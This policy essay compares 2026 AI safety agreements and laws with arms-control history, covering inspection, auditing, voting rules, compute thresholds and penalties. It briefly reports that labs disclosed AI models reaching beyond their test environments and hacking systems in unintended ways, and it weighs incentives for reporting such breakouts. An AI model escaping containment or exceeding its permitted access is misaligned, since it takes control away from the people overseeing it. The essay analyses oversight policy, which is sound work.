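On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls on models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. One clause concerns models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

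The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

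On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call. The opening of the text in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results", but the commitments are weaker. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and that the signers will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training.

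The published lists of signers differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six governments and ten companies, based on a Canadian government statement. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, while Microsoft signed only the one in Paris.

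The United States also announced an AI dialogue with China in September, and a channel for AI incidents. Only two of the main commitments are laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that apply to such models in August 2026.

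| | What is promised | Who checks | What the checker may see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Internal controls, an audit and board oversight | An auditor that the company hires | Left to the company and its auditor | No legal penalty |
| **Paris Call** | Shared methods of evaluation, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" | Left to existing arrangements | No penalty |
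| **US–China dialogue and channel** | Talks and contact about incidents | Nobody | What the other government chooses to share | No announced penalty |
| **California's SB 53** | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | State officials, who receive reports but make no routine inspections | The reports, and summaries of risks from models in internal use | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
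| **EU AI Act** | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the largest models | The Commission's AI Office | Documents on request; it can also demand access to the model, including source code | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

The EU law is the closest of the five to a nuclear safeguards agreement, because an official can demand to examine the model itself. But it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and a developer may keep its most capable model for its own use. California's law covers some of that internal use, though officials have to rely on the company's summary. The US-China channel looks more like the BWC's yearly reports, which nobody checks.

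### Starting with weak checks or none

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need to be built on effective verification. The BWC's history supports this conclusion, since the treaty began without inspectors and still has none after half a century. On this view, governments should include inspections in an AI treaty from the start rather than hope to add them later.

Nuclear safeguards are a partial counterexample. The IAEA's founding statute of 1957 provided for inspectors, but the agency's first detailed rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The agency gained much wider powers after the discoveries in Iraq. The ban on chemical weapons also started without checks, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and governments did not agree on inspections until the 1990s.

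A weak start can therefore sometimes be overcome, but the IAEA had an advantage that the BWC lacked. By 1991 it had inspectors, a budget and a board, and it could make some of the changes under its existing authority. BWC members would have had to create all of these in a new agreement. Expanding inspectors' access is easier than getting countries to accept inspectors in the first place, so even a narrow right of access in the first AI agreement would be worth having.

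By this test the White House accord is better than nothing, because outsiders will examine the companies' controls, but it gives no government a right to examine them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". Vague promises do sometimes lead to binding agreements. Article IX of the BWC committed members to keep negotiating a chemical weapons ban, and they finished one after 20 years.

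### Who employs the inspectors

The BWC's four-person support unit is an obvious argument for paying for permanent technical staff, and the inspections in Iraq provide another. UNSCOM, the commission that exposed Iraq's biological programme, relied heavily on experts on loan from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work as cover for its own spying, which supported Iraq's complaints about the inspectors. The body that replaced UNSCOM employed its staff directly as UN officials.

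Temporary teams can work too. In 2013 a small UN team with no permanent staff confirmed within weeks that someone had used sarin on a large scale near Damascus. But most of its members came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so the UN relied on expertise funded and maintained under another treaty. A large permanent staff does not guarantee success either, as the IAEA's failure in Iraq in the 1980s showed.

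The accord leaves the checking to private auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord fails to define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a contract that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from demanding standards, but the history of accounting supports her. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such arrangements and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

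Some of the studies that Hatz reviewed propose that private firms audit a company's management and security under public supervision, while government experts run the tests that matter most for safety. A government would then not need to hire hundreds of auditors, but it would still have to hire people who can test a frontier model, and AI companies pay such people very well.

### Rules that one member can block

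The consensus rule has clearly harmed the BWC, and other agreements have the same problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods among about 40 countries, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. In 2024 the United States and several allies responded by adopting matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement, but those controls apply only among countries that already agreed on them.

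The IAEA's Board can act by majority vote. Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the countries with the most at stake can expect to be on the Board. A similar arrangement might persuade the United States and China to accept majority votes in an AI body, though neither has shown any sign of wanting one.

Consensus has also worked better between two countries than among many. Under the START I treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) officials settled disputes in a joint commission where both sides had to agree. But the commission under its successor, New START, stopped meeting, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. No voting rule could have prevented that, because either member of a two-country treaty can stop cooperating.

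An agreement between the United States and China would face the same difficulty. Its drafters could still decide what happens when the two sides disagree. The chemical treaty's rule on demanded inspections and the Iran deal's snapback clause both let a measure go ahead by default. For AI, chip sales to a country could stop automatically if that country missed a declaration or turned inspectors away, and resume only by agreement. But the suppliers would have to enforce the cutoff, and they would lose sales by doing so.

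### Limits that go out of date

The case for numerical limits is that inspectors can measure them. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union could keep its SS-25, a longer-range missile that was hard to tell from the banned SS-20 when in its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from outside the canister. According to Hatz, Hickey argued in a 2024 study that governments should look for ways to make permitted and restricted AI systems similarly easy to distinguish.

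Limits on training compute are measurable too, but they age much faster than missiles. European lawmakers settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has since fallen tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, then after three years a developer could match such a model with

10^25 ÷ 10^3 = 10^22 operations

At the lowest estimate, 2.2 times a year, the answer is about 10^24. Either way, a model as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind could now fall outside the presumption. DeepSeek-R1's training was below both the European and Californian limits.

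Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The Commission can change the European threshold without new legislation, and can apply the same duties to a smaller model if it judges the model's capabilities or reach great enough. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year, but changing the definition takes legislation.

The chemical treaty shows that updates can be slow even when the need is obvious. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 was not on any of the treaty's lists. Members agreed to add that family of agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. By Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall almost 180-fold in that time.

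Using the agent was always illegal, because the treaty's general ban covers whatever its lists miss. For AI, combining a compute limit with a ban based on purpose seems better than using either alone. The limit could determine which developers have to open their records. An outdated limit would then cause some missed inspections, but it would not make a dangerous model legal.

### Penalties and honest reporting

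Iran and North Korea both had time to exploit disagreements over how to respond to them, which is a reason to agree on penalties before anyone breaks the rules. But agreeing in advance did not make members of the chemical weapons treaty act quickly against Syria. The treaty allows them to suspend a violator's rights, yet they took away Syria's vote in the OPCW only in 2021, years after the first attacks.

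The size of a penalty matters as well. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, while one violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of its revenue. A company that expects to earn billions from a new model won't delay the release to avoid the California fine, though it might do so to avoid publicity about a violation.

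But heavy automatic penalties can discourage people from admitting mistakes. Romania and Libya came forward about past nuclear violations, and the Security Council punished neither for them. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional error through a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, and the reports help airlines prevent accidents. AI companies may be less willing to disclose that a model has broken out of a test if doing so brings a large fine. The sensible rule would treat companies leniently if they report an incident quickly and severely if they hide it.

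An incident-reporting rule works only if companies know what to report. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that developers should decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. The signers of the Paris Call say they see value in aligning how they classify incidents, but they have not published a common definition.

### What members get in return

Wasil and colleagues recommend sharing the benefits of AI to encourage countries to join an agreement, as the nuclear and chemical agencies do with peaceful technology. But countries can misuse what they receive, as India did with its Canadian reactor. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that had received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Benefits are also a weaker incentive when countries can get them without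 joining, as India did again in 2008.

AI has one advantage here, because a company that provides a model over the internet can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas Canada could not easily take its reactor back. Members of an AI agreement could therefore receive access to powerful models, or to computing time in monitored data centres, without receiving the weights or the chips.

Governments may not value that offer much, because the supplier could cut them off during an unrelated dispute. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarises, would have the leading countries regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. Critics of such clubs warn that they could deepen the divide between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. Many NPT members already have that complaint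 about nuclear weapons. Open-weight models weaken the offer further, since a country that can download a model a few months behind the best has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders argued that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Many researchers have since discussed the idea, and Hatz finds that most of their analyses stress its limitations, including that software is hard to monitor, agencies are slow and the IAEA itself has trouble with enforcement.

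These objections apply to some of an agency's possible jobs more than others. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres, and other staff could collect incident reports and compare test methods. Certifying that a country has no dangerous model anywhere would be much harder, because a copy of a model fits on a pocket drive. Several researchers therefore expect or prefer a set of overlapping bodies rather than one agency. That would allow governments to start with the easier jobs, but companies could exploit any gaps between the bodies.

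An existing agency can be useful in ways its founders didn't plan. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish scientists detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had negotiated a convention at the IAEA that obliges members to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. They moved this quickly partly because the agency and its experts were already in place. The Soviet Union joined despite the Cold War, since every country wanted warning of the next accident. This is an encouraging precedent for the incident channel between the United States and China, but countries accept a duty to report accidents much more readily than limits on what they may build.

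The history of limits is less encouraging. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity and no country could veto punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none yet, wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

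In a 2025 RAND report, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz's summary, they contrast it with the NPT, which they think became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable situation looks like and how collective restraint would benefit them.

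The argument explains the Baruch Plan well, but restraint can be attractive for reasons other than mutual vulnerability. Nixon gave up biological weapons largely because his advisers thought they were of little use. That reason probably won't apply to AI, which the American and Chinese governments both consider enormously valuable. The NPT also limited other countries far more than it limited the superpowers. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists than on slowing their own developers, though third countries would recognise that the two powers were again restricting others more than themselves.

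In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments have misjudged their interests. He says fear of a rival leads them to drop safety rules and reduces international cooperation to "toothless declarations". He thinks they gain little in return because no lead lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, for example, shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. If he is right, a country loses less through restraint than its leaders believe.

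However, a small gap can make restraint harder. A country that is years ahead can pause and keep its lead, while one that is two months ahead may fear losing it if it stops to run more tests. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Abiri's figures also describe models that others can test, so they will not reassure a government that suspects its rival of hiding a stronger one. Inspections of the largest data centres could reduce that suspicion, so the two governments have a reason to try such inspections together before agreeing on any limit.
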